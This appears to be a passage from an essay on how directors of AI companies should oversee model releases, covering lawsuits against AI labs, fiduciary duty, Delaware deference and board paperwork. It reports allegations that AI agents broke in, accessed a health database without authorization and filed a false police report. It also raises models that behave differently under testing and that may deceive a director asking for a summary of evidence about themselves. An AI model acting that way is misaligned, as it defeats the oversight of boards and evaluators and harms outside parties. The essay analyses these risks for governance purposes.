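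In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in San Francisco in November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies are building systems they can't reliably control, and cite the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, unauthorized access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These allegations are unproven. The groups' standing to sue and their claims depend on California law, not on owning stock. Because they sue the companies and not the directors, what any board knew is not the central issue.

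The class action is the only one of these about a particular model's launch. According to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, an investor alleges that Sundar Pichai made Gemini 3.5 Pro seem on track when its training results were disappointing. The complaint is about honesty toward investors rather than fiduciary duty, and a board can delay a model without misleading anyone. Still, directors may notice that the suit followed a late release rather than a dangerous one.

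### Directors owe the duty to the company, not to the people a model harms

If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But stockholders can't lose more than their stock is worth, so if the company is worth $852 billion, their expected loss is about $850 million. A board that counted only stockholders' losses would ignore more than nine-tenths of the harm. The people who would suffer that harm could not sue the directors for ignoring it, and insurance might not help them either. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic's warning, in a filing, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

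But stockholders' interests are much closer to the public's when disasters are smaller. A model that shuts down ten hospitals could cost its maker billions in lawsuits and lost customers without bankrupting it, so even a board that cares only about profit needs to know about the danger. OpenAI already faces several wrongful death suits over ChatGPT. The information directors gather to protect the company can also protect outsiders.

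Anthropic's public benefit charter requires its directors to weigh the other nine-tenths of the harm, but under section 365 they owe no duty to the people affected on account of those people's interests. Victims still need other laws, and the objection is right about the largest disasters.

### Courts defer to directors who take risks

Delaware courts protect bold decisions partly because investors can spread their money. An investor with equal stakes in fifty companies loses 2% if one fails, and may gain a great deal if another succeeds. This reasoning does not hold when a failure injures people who never invested. If an informed board accepted a 2% chance of a catastrophe, a judge would still not ask whether 2% was too high. Discussing the August Boeing ruling, the law firm Skadden stresses that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized."

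Delaware has little reason to become stricter, either. Skadden notes that other states are trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. Texas lets listed corporations require a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, before stockholders can sue on the company's behalf.

But judges apply the same presumption in a board's favor whether it launches a profitable model or, on good information, holds it back for a month. That protection is valuable when investors are suing over late models and competitors are launching new ones every few weeks.

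The public benefit form gives directors more protection when they delay a release, since they can justify the delay by the public's interest alone. OpenAI Group's charter may go further and limit risk-taking. Directors who knowingly approved a dangerous release for the revenue would be violating the charter's rule that they consider only the mission on safety questions, and a court might well treat that as bad faith. No court appears to have tested this. For an ordinary corporation, fiduciary law does not limit how much risk directors can take, so any limit would have to come from legislation.

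### Fear of liability produces paper

After *Van Gorkom*, boards that sold companies routinely bought fairness opinions, which the court had not required. An AI company's board could just as easily buy a reassuring letter from a friendly testing firm. Its lawyers could add 400 pages of test results, along with minutes stating that the directors "engaged in robust discussion." The August Boeing ruling gives boards more reason to do this, because extensive reporting helped the directors win. Lawyers also have a reason to keep the most candid analysis out of the board papers, since stockholders can usually get those but not internal emails.

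Directors are already struggling with the volume of their board papers. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that some now use AI tools to get through them and to suggest challenging questions. If a director asks the company's newest model to summarize the evidence on whether that model deceives people, the summary may itself be deceptive.

Much of this objection is correct, but it applies only to poor documentation. To write "we think there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw", someone must settle on a number, which a colleague can then dispute. Directors also don't need a thick file to protect themselves, since they rarely have to pay for carelessness.

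A public benefit charter probably makes the board's paperwork worse, because the directors' lawyers will want a record showing that the board considered everyone's interests. A board could satisfy them by putting the same paragraph about humanity's interests in every packet. It would do better to name the group that the model under review is most likely to hurt and estimate how severe the harm would be.

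### Directors cannot judge the technical evidence

Most directors could not tell a good cyber evaluation from a bad one. They can ask the head of safety, but then the head of safety is in effect making the decision, and section 141(e) protects the directors when they follow that advice. Their questions may even do harm if managers and the public mistake them for an independent check. Adding an expert or two to the board helps only a little, because experts disagree about how to test frontier models, and test results could mislead them too if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

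Yet directors in the decided cases needed no technical training to ask the most useful questions. Trans Union's directors could have asked where the $55 share price came from, and Clovis's could have asked why a slide was marked "Unconfirmed." A retired banker on an AI company's board can ask which version of a model the testers used, who disagrees with the recommendation, and what test result would have stopped the launch. If the answers contradict the board packet, the board can hire its own expert or delay the release.

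Directors have to decide how much risk is worth taking, and knowing how to run an evaluation doesn't settle that. Directors' questions to the company's experts won't expose a subtle error that all of those experts have missed, so a board should not treat good answers as proof that a model is safe.

Technical knowledge covers even less of the job at a public benefit corporation, because directors must also judge what benefits the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about public benefit or know how to measure it. A board of AI researchers could understand every test result and still need someone from outside the industry to ask who would be worse off.
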